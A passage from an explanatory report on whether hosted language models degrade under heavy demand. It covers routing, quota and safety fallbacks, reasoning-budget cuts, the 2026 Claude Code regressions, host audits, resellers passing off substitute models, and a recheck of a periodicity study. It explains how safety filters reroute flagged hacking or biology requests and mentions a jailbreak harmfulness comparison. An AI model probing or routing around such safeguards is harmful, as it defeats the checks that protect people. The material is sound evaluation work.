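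| 16% | Once per session | 582 | 27.5 |

Both routers lead to the same total number of bad answers, but sticky routing gives them to fewer users, each of whom is much worse off. At 0.8%, most affected users would get one odd reply under the other router and forget it, whereas sticky routing gives 39 users a whole bad session. Those 39 would say with some confidence that the model had got worse, and the other 961 would say that they were imagining it. Anthropic did receive contradictory reports of this kind.

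Sticky routing, which can keep a whole conversation on one server, also affects evaluation. If a tester sends 1,000 questions in one long conversation, the score may reflect a single server, and repeating the questions in that conversation would not show how the other servers perform. Sending each question as a separate conversation gives a score that reflects the mix of servers behind the endpoint.

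### New versions behind the same menu item

Some services offer a label that points to their newest model, as ChatGPT did with Latest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users who had chosen Latest moved to GPT-6 at the same reasoning effort, while those who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model. The switch was tied to the release schedule, not to load.

Retiring a model also changes which model answers in old conversations. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* says that older chats now run on GPT-5.5 equivalents and may produce different outputs. New models also roll out gradually, so two subscribers on the same plan can get different models on the same day. A tester who compares Monday's results with Friday's should therefore pin an exact version, because otherwise a release on Wednesday could look like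 an effect of traffic.

### Routing by difficulty and quota

In 2025, the GPT-5 generation of ChatGPT sent requests that needed more thought to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. It also had a fallback for heavy users, which OpenAI described in the GPT-5 system card, its published account of the model: "Once usage limits are reached, a mini version of each model handles remaining queries" (quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms).

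OpenAI has changed the details several times. From March 2026, paying users who ran out of GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini instead. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), they could not select that model themselves. They could therefore evaluate it in ChatGPT only after using up their quota.

By June, subscribers to the Plus and Go plans could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours before ChatGPT switched them to a mini version. Someone who entered a 200-question test one question at a time, without a break, would have got the last 40 answers from the smaller model. ChatGPT could also switch from the fast Instant setting to the Thinking model for a hard question, and it did not always show a trace of the reasoning when the reasoning was brief. Users on paid plans could turn off the automatic switch to Thinking.

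How soon a user reaches a fixed quota depends on their own use, not on how busy the service is. But OpenAI described the limits for free users as dynamic and listed "system conditions" among the factors that could change them. If those conditions include load, free users reached their limit sooner when the service was busy, and a mini model would then have taken over under the rule in the GPT-5 system card. Of the routing rules OpenAI has documented, this comes closest to graceful degradation in response to demand. However, "system conditions" is vague, and OpenAI gives no figures for how far the limits moved.

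The rule did not last. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports that OpenAI removed the limits on free text chats in August 2026 and made GPT-5.6 Luna the default. Free users now get Luna at all hours, and it also powers their Think button. Subscribers still get a different model, but that difference does not change with load.

Quotas still determine which model answers some subscribers' requests. When people on the $200 Pro plan reach their weekly GPT-6 Pro limit, they are automatically switched to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. Users who exhaust other thinking allowances may continue with "another available model", which OpenAI does not name.

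ChatGPT users who choose the same menu option and ask the same question can now get different amounts of reasoning, depending on their plan. In October 2026, OpenAI told Plus and Pro subscribers that Instant would no longer move to a higher thinking level for complex requests, even if they asked it to think harder. On the Business plan, however, ChatGPT can add reasoning while the menu still shows Instant, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

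Sometimes the customer, rather than the provider, chooses the cheaper model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a switch, available in June 2026 to organizations that pay by usage, that sent reasoning requests from the automatic setting to Thinking mini, which used none of the organization's credits. An administrator could turn it on for everyone in the organization, so an employee's weaker answers could result from the employer's choice rather than OpenAI's.

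### Routing for safety

A provider may also send a request to another model because the request looks risky. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that moved emotional or sensitive messages in ChatGPT to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 meant for them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Nick Turley said that routing happened message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder pointed out that users who didn't ask had no clear sign of the switch.

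*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes similar rerouting in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When filters flagged a request as possible hacking, Codex sent it to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking, and displayed a notice. After repeated flags, Codex could reroute all of the account's requests, including harmless ones.

In *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber describes a February day when Codex worked normally in the morning, then became much slower in the afternoon and felt like a different model. The logs listed GPT-5.2, although the subscriber had selected GPT-5.3-Codex. The safety filter probably caused the switch, but the timing alone would have suggested heavy afternoon traffic. For newer models, OpenAI runs an extra check and offers a retry on a faster, weaker model, which the user can decline.

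When safety filters flag a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models, an Opus model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology and chemistry requests currently go to Opus 5, and flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, a label shows which model answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The filters also check files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar rules for the Opus models.

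This openness partly results from a reversal. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that made it less effective at some work on building advanced language models, without notifying the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's apology from June 2026. Anthropic had chosen an invisible safeguard because a visible one can be probed and so takes longer to make robust. Flagged requests of this kind now visibly fall back to another model.

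On the API, customers must opt in to fallbacks. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* specifies that only a safety refusal triggers one. If the requested model is overloaded, the customer gets an error rather than a substitute model. This is firmer evidence than a general denial because customers can check the rule against the responses they receive, at least as to which model is named.

Load can still change the outcome in one case, when the filter declines a request while the fallback model is overloaded. The API then skips the fallback and returns the refusal. A borderline question about malware might get an answer from Opus at night and a refusal at noon, although the filter declined it both times. The service would therefore look more cautious at busy hours to an evaluator who counted refusals.

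These rules make a model's dangerous abilities harder to measure from outside. When someone tests Fable 5's hacking skills in the app, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged tasks. A tester who uses the API without fallbacks gets refusals on those tasks. In both cases the score measures the product with its safeguards, and it may be far below what Fable 5 could do without them.

### What a model name guarantees

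API responses usually include a field with the model's name. In Anthropic's API, this field gives the model that produced the returned message, even if the customer requested another, so it can be used to spot fallbacks. When an answer is streamed, however, the opening event gives the requested model's name. If the filter stops that model partway through, another model finishes the answer and only later entries identify it, so a program that reads only the opening event will record the wrong name.

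With sticky routing, Anthropic records which model took over after a fallback and, for about an hour, can send later turns directly to it. Those turns contain no marker of a switch, because no model declined them. The response still correctly names the model that answered, but a test that looked only for the marker would count those turns as answers from the original model.

The model name an app displays can also differ from the name in the page's underlying data. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that ChatGPT answers labelled "5.6 Sol" were listed in that data as GPT-5.5 mini. OpenAI replied that it had improved the behaviour and that it may temporarily limit access to some models because of an account's activity, but it did not explain the label. The evidence comes from users, and the thread doesn't establish how many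 people were affected, but an evaluator who works through an app should not rely on the displayed name alone.

Even an accurate model name describes only part of the served configuration. A dated name, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, identifies a particular release but not the numerical precision, chip type, serving software or batch size. When Anthropic's router sent short requests to the long-context servers, Sonnet 4 still answered them, so nobody could have detected the misrouting from the name. Providers also supply the name themselves, so a dishonest reseller can report any name.

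## Cutting reasoning, context and answers short

A provider can keep a model's weights, precision and hardware exactly as they were in testing and still get weaker answers, by giving the model less text to work with or less room to write. It can shorten:

- the reasoning that the model produces before its answer, either with a hard limit on tokens or by lowering the reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much the model thinks
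- the conversation history, by dropping the oldest messages or replacing them with a summary
- retrieved text, by passing on three passages from a search instead of ten
- the KV cache, by deleting some of the stored results for earlier tokens
- the answer, with a cap or an instruction to be brief

Which cut saves the most depends on the request. Nie and colleagues' approximation for a request's memory use, s·o + o²/2 for a prompt of s tokens and an output of o tokens, gives these savings:

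| Cut | 8,000-token document, 500-token answer | 500-token question, 8,000 tokens of reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the prompt | 48% | 6% |
| Halve the output | 51% | 72% |

For reasoning models, then, the output is by far the most tempting thing to shorten.

Engineers use the word "eviction" for two things. When vLLM evicts a request, it later recomputes the cache, so nothing is lost apart from rounding differences. Other methods permanently delete some tokens from the cache, unlike an 8-bit cache, which keeps every token at lower precision. These methods score each stored token, often by how much attention it has received from later tokens, and keep the top scorers along with the most recent text.

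The software has to choose which entries to delete before anyone knows which ones later questions will need. Suppose a user uploads a contract, asks for a summary, and then asks about the notice period in clause 14. The summary may be fine, but if the software has deleted the entries for clause 14, the model has to answer the second question from whatever traces of the clause remain in the other entries. A test with one question per document could easily miss this problem.

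### Accuracy and the length of reasoning

Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, measured how much accuracy a model gains from longer reasoning. They ran Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks with enforced reasoning budgets, using 250 questions per setting and averaging three runs. They then fitted a curve to each benchmark:

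$$p(\ell) = D + A\,(1 - e^{-b\ell})$$

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and p the chance of a correct answer. D is the accuracy with no reasoning, A is the most that reasoning can add, and b sets how quickly the gain arrives. Their fitted values give these accuracies:

| Benchmark | No reasoning | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0% | 5.2% | 18.5% | 49.0% |
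| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 0% | 10.7% | 29.6% | 43.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.6% | 34.6% | 48.4% | 62.1% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 14.8% | 56.5% | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.7% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 49.0% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |

These figures are points on smooth fitted curves, and the top of the GSM8K curve is implausibly high, since the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored only about 94% in Xin and colleagues' tests. But the differences between the tasks are much too large for the fitting to explain. Cutting the budget from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 doesn't lower scores on the two school tests, but it lowers the AIME score by about 30 points. A provider that tested the cut only on easy questions would conclude that it did not reduce accuracy.

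Commercial services usually offer named effort levels instead of token counts, and these can control more than reasoning. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), effort also affects how many files the model reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. A lower setting can therefore reduce checking as well as reasoning.

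The effect on hard tasks can be large. By the newsletter criticalinsights's reading of the results, Fable 5's score on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, rises from about 11.5% at low effort to about 31% at maximum. A Fable 5 score reported without its effort level could be off by a factor of nearly three.

On easy tasks, lowering effort may not lower scores. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, gave one mid-tier model a coding task with eight planted faults and a set of ten mathematics and counting problems, three times each at low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks. Only the time changed, and high effort took about 50% longer than low on the coding task. Saxton thinks this is because neither task was "short of thinking", and he doesn't extend the result to long, hard work. He also quotes Anthropic's advice that too much effort can make answers worse, so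 a lower setting isn't always a downgrade.

### How one user's reasoning delays everyone else

Longer reasoning also keeps the server busy. Ozbas and Bastopcu model a single server that handles one request at a time in order of arrival. If requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and each takes a time S to process, the average wait in the queue is:

$$E[W] = \frac{\lambda\,E[S^2]}{2\,(1-\lambda\,E[S])}$$

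The term λE[S] is the share of time the server is busy, and the wait grows without limit as this share approaches 1. Long requests delay others disproportionately because the numerator squares service time, so a request that takes twice as long counts four times as much.

In their measurements, each reasoning token took 12 to 14 milliseconds. Assume a request every ten seconds on average, with the six benchmarks equally common. The formulas then give:

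| Reasoning budget | Average accuracy | Average time per request, including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.1 seconds |
| 100 tokens each | 32.5% | 1.5 seconds |
| 500 tokens each | 46.8% | 12 seconds |
| 700 tokens each | 50.7% | 47 seconds |
| Best budget for each task | 39.8% | 2.2 seconds |

Going from 500 to 700 tokens per request raises accuracy by four points but makes everyone wait almost four times as long. Above about 780 tokens per request, the queue never stops growing.

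The last row depends on how much a correct answer is worth, which Ozbas and Bastopcu set at 30 seconds of average delay. The best policy then allows about 340 reasoning tokens for GSM8K, 345 for BBH, 30 for ARC-Challenge, and none for the other three. AIME would get none even on an idle server, because each extra token takes more time than its small gain in accuracy is worth at that setting. Someone willing to wait two minutes for an answer to a hard problem would choose very different limits.

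Ozbas and Bastopcu keep the arrival rate fixed. If that rate doubles, the best budget under their equations falls to about 258 tokens for GSM8K and about 229 for BBH. Accuracy falls from 76% to 68% on GSM8K and from 47% to 38% on BBH. A provider that followed this policy as traffic changed would deliberately lower quality at busy times, which is defensible because the users in the queue benefit. An evaluator who tested the same service at a quiet hour would get the higher scores.

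Real engines batch requests, so their waits would not follow this formula closely. The provider would also have to guess what kind of task each request is before setting its budget. The paper's results are calculations and simulations of what a sensible operator might do, and are not evidence that any company does it.

### Good answers that arrive too late

Under load, a service can become less useful even if nobody shortens its reasoning, context or answers. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied this in *Late but Valuable*, using a simulated laboratory where a model reads noisy measurements of a sample and decides whether to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting a sample earns 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing it. If the model's answer misses its deadline, the system rejects the sample. The rules of the simulation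 are fully known, so the expected value of every decision can be calculated exactly.

For the load experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues served Qwen3-8B with vLLM on one A6000 GPU. They sent requests in simultaneous bursts of 8 or 56, with a deadline of 45 seconds. They compared a thinking mode, which reasons first, with a fast mode, which answers directly in about seven tokens. These are the averages for the thinking answers:

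| | 8 requests at once | 56 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the first token | 2.1 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| Time generating the answer | 37.3 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Speed of each answer | 35.8 tokens per second | 17.4 tokens per second |
| Length of each answer | 1,359 tokens | 1,430 tokens |
| Total output of the server | 140 tokens per second | 438 tokens per second |
| Valid answers within 45 seconds | 79.2% | 1.4% |

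An answer had time for about 1,500 tokens before the deadline at the lower load (35.8 tokens per second for the remaining 43 seconds) and about 600 at the higher load. The fast answers slowed from 2.6 seconds to 14.2, but they all still arrived in time. The extra load therefore widened thinking mode's disadvantage by 0.197 points per decision (95% confidence interval 0.139 to 0.255).

The model was the same at both loads, and its answers were about the same length. Someone who graded the finished answers without timing them would probably not have noticed a difference. The server's total output had tripled, so an operator watching only throughput would have seen an improvement.

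Simultaneous bursts are harsher than ordinary traffic, though. Barazandeh and colleagues used them because 56 simulated laboratories running at once, with the model's thinking turned off, had not fully loaded the GPU. The result also comes from one small model on one GPU. The mechanism should apply to any service with a time limit, but the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

A deadline can also discard the more useful answers. In a separate experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues collected Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to 1,200 decisions and checked which would have met a deadline of 2.1 seconds. About 45% of the answers generated with thinking switched on would have met it. These were worth an average of 0.05 points more than rejecting the sample, while the late ones were worth 0.25 points more. Of the on-time answers, 96% used no thinking tokens, because the model determines how much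 it reasons even when thinking is switched on.

An evaluator who measured speed and quality separately would multiply the share of answers that arrived on time by the average value of all answers, and expect a gain of 0.073 per decision. The actual gain was 0.023. Comparing only similar decisions reduced the error, but the prediction was still about twice the actual gain. A repeat with 300 new decisions found the same pattern.

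A deadline can change which model is best. On a set of decisions balanced between easy, conflicting and hard ones, Claude Opus 5.5 gained an average of 0.454 points when late answers counted. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, it gained 0.047, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 in fast mode gained 0.284. Opus was slowest on the hard decisions, where a stronger model was most needed, taking a median of 7.8 seconds compared with 2.8 on easy ones.

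### Three changes to Claude Code

The three product changes that Anthropic blamed for the spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code all cut something short:

| Change | In force | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter delays |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Cheaper, faster restarts |
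| Instruction to keep text short | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less wordy output |

At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained the change in a dialog box. When users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Most people still left it on medium, although Axios quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that a user's choice carries over to the next session. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Cowork, another Anthropic product, or in the Claude desktop app. Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong trade-off, and then set the default for Opus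 4.7 to "xhigh", a level above high.

The second change began as a way to save computation. Anthropic keeps a conversation's cache between messages but removes it after a period of inactivity to make room for other caches. When the user returns, the model has to reprocess the whole conversation, which can take a lot of computation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* repeats Cherny's example of a 900,000-token session in which one message after an hour's break would use up a significant part of the user's allowance.

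Anthropic therefore decided to delete the older reasoning from a session once it had been idle for an hour. This was supposed to happen once, when the user came back, but a bug made it happen on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. Claude could still see what it had done but had less and less record of why, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also kept the cache from working, so a change meant to save computation probably increased it. Anthropic believes the cache problem is why some users ran through their limits faster than expected.

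The third change was an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that Claude Code sends with every request. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and Anthropic had already tried to reduce this through training. The company later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of them, the instruction had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic withdrew it the same month.

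InfoQ also cites a Reddit user's report that brevity instructions remained in the prompt after that, and treats the user's successful workaround as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. This support is weak because the workaround also changed several other things.

### Why Anthropic's tests did not stop them

Anthropic's tests failed in a different way each time. They detected the loss from medium effort, but the company judged it small enough to accept. Either the tests understated how much the loss would matter in daily use, or the company gave too much weight to speed.

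The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which few tests would recreate. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

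Anthropic tested the length instruction for several weeks and saw no loss, because its evaluations did not include the one whose score later fell by 3%. The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, to have more employees use the public build, and to introduce changes gradually if they might reduce the model's intelligence.

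Users also had trouble seeing what was happening, because the changes affected different groups at different times and the reports looked like a vague general decline. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found, according to InfoQ, that reasoning had become shallower and that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. But Anthropic had also begun hiding the reasoning from the interface. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this affected only what users saw, not how much the model reasoned. Missing reasoning in a log was therefore poor evidence that the model had reasoned less. The shift towards editing first is better evidence, because hiding the reasoning can't cause it.

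### Deliberate changes and deliberate degradation

Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is hard to reconcile with this history. Two of the three changes, lowering the default effort and limiting the length of answers, were deliberate product decisions. The company also meant to delete old reasoning, but not on every turn.

Anthropic intended all three changes, but it knowingly accepted somewhat weaker answers only when it lowered the default effort. It did that in return for speed, and told users so. It had tested the length instruction for a loss of quality and found none, and a bug caused most of the damage in the idle sessions. The statement holds up if "our models" means the weights, which Anthropic did not change. It is much less reassuring to someone who pays for Claude Code, where the effort setting and the system prompt are as much a part of the served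 configuration as the weights.

Critics also doubted the reasons Anthropic gave. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company had pruned idle sessions to cut costs and that "latency" was a convenient excuse. Anthropic told Fortune that computing power is a constraint across the industry but denied that this was why it lowered the default effort. Both motives are plausible, and because shorter reasoning saves both time and computation, it is impossible to tell from the change which one mattered more.

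These changes did not depend on load, even if scarce capacity was the motive for them. The medium default and the length instruction applied at all hours, and the bug depended on how long a session had been idle. Comparing day and night scores in late March would have shown no difference, but comparing February with March could have revealed the change in effort.

Maier (2026) argues more generally in *Both Columns, One Vendor* that a seller can set the quality of a hosted model through a control that buyers cannot read, without any fault or bad intent. The Claude Code episode supports part of this. Anthropic changed quality through the default effort setting and a few lines of the system prompt, but users could read the effort setting, and many could change it. The system prompt is closer to what Maier describes. Another commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt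 after publishing benchmarks that used an older one, and asked the company to at least tell users when it changes the prompt.

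## Does quality fall when demand is high? The measurements

Some operators, including Microsoft with Bing and Z.ai with GLM-5, have described cases where load made their own answers worse. Outsiders have found this much harder to show. They have good evidence that endpoints often differ from the model they are named after, and some evidence that endpoints change over time, but almost no evidence that load is the cause.

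### Hosts compared with a reference

Open models allow the cleanest comparison, because anyone can download the weights and run a trusted copy, or reference model, to compare with an endpoint. In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) made this comparison for 31 endpoints across four Llama models. Their test, which compares two samples of text, flagged 11 of the 31. It was set to flag 5% of endpoints that matched the reference model, so one or two of the 11 may be false alarms. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than an entirely different language model would have. But a different distribution of answers isn't necessarily worse, and the market has since moved to other models.

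In late 2025, Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks, directly measured the accuracy of several open models through different hosts, using four runs each on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The Decoder reports that Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored about 80% at the best of 15 hosts and below 40% at the worst. Changing the prompt and temperature for another model moved its score only between 74% and 80%, a difference that could be chance with so few questions.

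Much of the gap came from the software around the model. Some hosts returned empty answers or cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, so OpenAI's open model gpt-oss performed the same there at all three reasoning levels.

Other hosts refused requests with a rate-limit error. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, a rule it does not normally use for its published scores. Fireworks scored around 80% when Epoch AI called it directly, but through OpenRouter it returned rate-limit errors and cut-off answers. A rate limit can be a fixed quota or a response to load, and the results don't show which it was here. Where load caused the errors, the score fell because requests were refused (load shedding), not because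 completed answers got worse.

Hosts also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. Evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out, which is when its endpoints are most likely to have bugs.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and services, began publishing a regular comparison in August 2026. It runs the official weights on its own machines and expresses each host's score as a percentage of that reference. The results varied by model:

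- For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on hard reasoning questions, because the model ran out of room before it had finished thinking.
- For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on a test of tool use, compared with 37% for the reference. Some also produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested setting.
- For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most hosts were statistically indistinguishable from the reference, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it.

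The reference model may itself run at reduced precision. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the DeepSeek reference uses 4-bit weights in its expert layers and an 8-bit KV cache, as the developer recommends. A host that matches this reference is serving the model as DeepSeek intended, which is probably what most customers want to know.

The index is much less useful for studying load. Each result is a dated snapshot, and a provider can ask for a new run. If several runs have the same date, Artificial Analysis uses the one with the fewest errors. That is a reasonable way to measure what an endpoint can do, but it tends to discard runs in which an overloaded server refused requests.

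These comparisons show that served models can differ from reference models, and that the difference is large for some hosts. Most of the causes Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis identified are static, such as token limits and faulty handling of tool calls.

### Resellers that may sell a different model

Outsiders can't download a closed model's weights, so they can only compare a reseller with the developer's own endpoint. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. The study found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

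Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three of the services. They used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged endpoints 3% of the time when they served the advertised model. At that rate, it would produce about one false alarm if all 24 endpoints served the advertised model.

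Some of the mismatches look like fraud. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and the "GPT-4o-mini" sold by another resembled Qwen2.5-7B. Two resellers' versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model behaved like DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a stronger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to do that, so these four may be fingerprinting errors or harmless redirects.

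The biggest loss of accuracy is also hard to explain by substitution. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through all three resellers, yet the fingerprints at all three matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers' nearly identical scores suggest a shared cause, perhaps a setting or a common supplier, but Zhang and colleagues say the accuracy results alone cannot establish it.

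Safety results changed too. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would have reported that Google's model was safer than it was.

The audit covers three unofficial resellers out of 17, so it provides little evidence about official endpoints. It also gives no information about load. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short series of tests could not show whether a reseller changed models from one period to another.

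### Endpoints that change over time

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tracked OpenAI models for 18 months, up to December 2025. They repeatedly asked the models to predict the bandgap of the same set of compounds, a property that determines how well a material conducts electricity. They measured the typical error in electronvolts (eV) and recorded how far it ever strayed from its own average:

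| Model | Average error | Largest deviation from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| GPT model fine-tuned for the task | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change of endpoint on November 20, 2024. That makes it the clearest result in the table, but it is unrelated to load. A customer sending the same prompts would have seen prediction quality shift within a day.

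The smaller figures are harder to interpret. The largest deviation tends to grow with the number of measurements even if nothing changes, and Venugopal and colleagues do not say how much variation they would expect from chance. The 9% for GPT-4 could be a real change or noise.

Dated model versions may be more stable. Over three months in 2025, one fixed version of GPT-4o showed no significant trend in the quality of its answers to a physics question. The study was mainly designed to look for a daily and weekly rhythm in answer quality.

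### The physics question asked 6,930 times

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) offers the most direct outside evidence that quality varies with demand. Tschisgale and Wulff reasoned that providers get more traffic during working hours and on weekdays, and may respond with measures that make answers cheaper to produce but worse. If so, scores should rise and fall in daily and weekly cycles.

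From August 5 to October 31, 2025, a program sent GPT-4o the same German Physics Olympiad question ten times every three hours through OpenAI's API. It always used the same dated model version, prompt and temperature. The question gives four statements about how long two batteries can power two bulbs, only one of which is true. An answer earned a quarter of a point for each statement it correctly accepted or rejected. A technical failure prevented data collection at nine of the 702 planned time points, leaving 6,930 answers with an average score of 0.632.

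Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten answers and ran a Fourier analysis on the series of averages. This method breaks a series down into cycles of different lengths and measures the strength, or power, of each. To test which cycles were likely to be more than chance, they shuffled the series 1,000 times to break up any cycles and repeated the analysis each time. They counted a cycle as significant if it was stronger in the original series than in 95% of the shuffled ones.

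Six rhythms passed, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance of the averages. Their combined effect moved the score by 0.139 points from lowest to highest, about 14% of the scale.

There was no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that changes over the week. A 24-hour cycle multiplied by a 7-day cycle shows up as two cycles, of 21 and 28 hours. They attribute the peaks at shorter periods to the same effect on a daily rhythm that isn't a smooth wave.

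### Does the rhythm survive a check?

The published numbers don't support a rhythm of that size. The following calculations are not in Tschisgale and Wulff's paper, but anyone can repeat them from its figures.

The analysis tested about 88 frequencies, each against its own 5% threshold, with no correction for testing so many. In a series with no rhythm, an average of about 4.4 frequencies (88 × 0.05) would pass by chance, which is not much below the six that passed here. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass in over a quarter of such series.

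The variance gives a second check. The powers of the six rhythms add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total, the variance of the ten-answer averages must be about 0.0069. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so even if the model never changed, averages of ten would vary through sampling alone:

$$\frac{0.00139}{0.203}\approx 0.0069\qquad\qquad \frac{0.26^2}{10}\approx 0.0068$$

The two figures are almost the same, so sampling noise explains nearly all the variation. If a fifth of the variation had been periodic, the variance would have been about 0.0083. Filling the nine missing points with the overall average, as Tschisgale and Wulff did, lowers the expected values by only about 1%. Chance would typically move the measured variance by about 5%, so a weaker rhythm is still possible, but one of the claimed size does not fit the data.

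The analysis picks out the six strongest frequencies and adds up the variance they explain, so noise can look like a rhythm that explains a fifth of the variance. Each frequency explains about 3.4%, and four or five chance peaks of that size would together appear to explain about 15%.

The missing 24-hour peak is another problem for the load explanation. Weekday afternoons are busier than Sunday afternoons, but on most services both are busier than the night. If quality followed demand, the daily rhythm would be weaker at weekends, but there would still be a clear 24-hour peak. That peak would disappear only if the hours with the best answers on some days had the worst answers on others.

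The 9.6-hour rhythm doesn't fit the theory well either. Tschisgale and Wulff say that a twice-daily rhythm changing over the week should appear at 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but their own formula gives 12.9 and 11.2 hours. The theory can fit 9.6 hours only if it also includes faster changes within the week, and with enough of those it can fit almost any period.

Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge that they tested only one model on one question, and that ten answers per time point left a lot of noise. They also had no measure of OpenAI's load and no locally run model for comparison, so they do not claim to have shown a cause. Their advice to spread measurements evenly over at least a full week is sensible whether or not the rhythm exists.

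The data are public, so someone could run a simpler test by choosing the busy hours in advance, from independent traffic records, and comparing the scores from those hours with the rest. If half the answers fell in those hours, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 points. The result would apply only to this question, but it would be easier to interpret than six cycles of unusual lengths.

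### Slower answers, but not clearly worse ones

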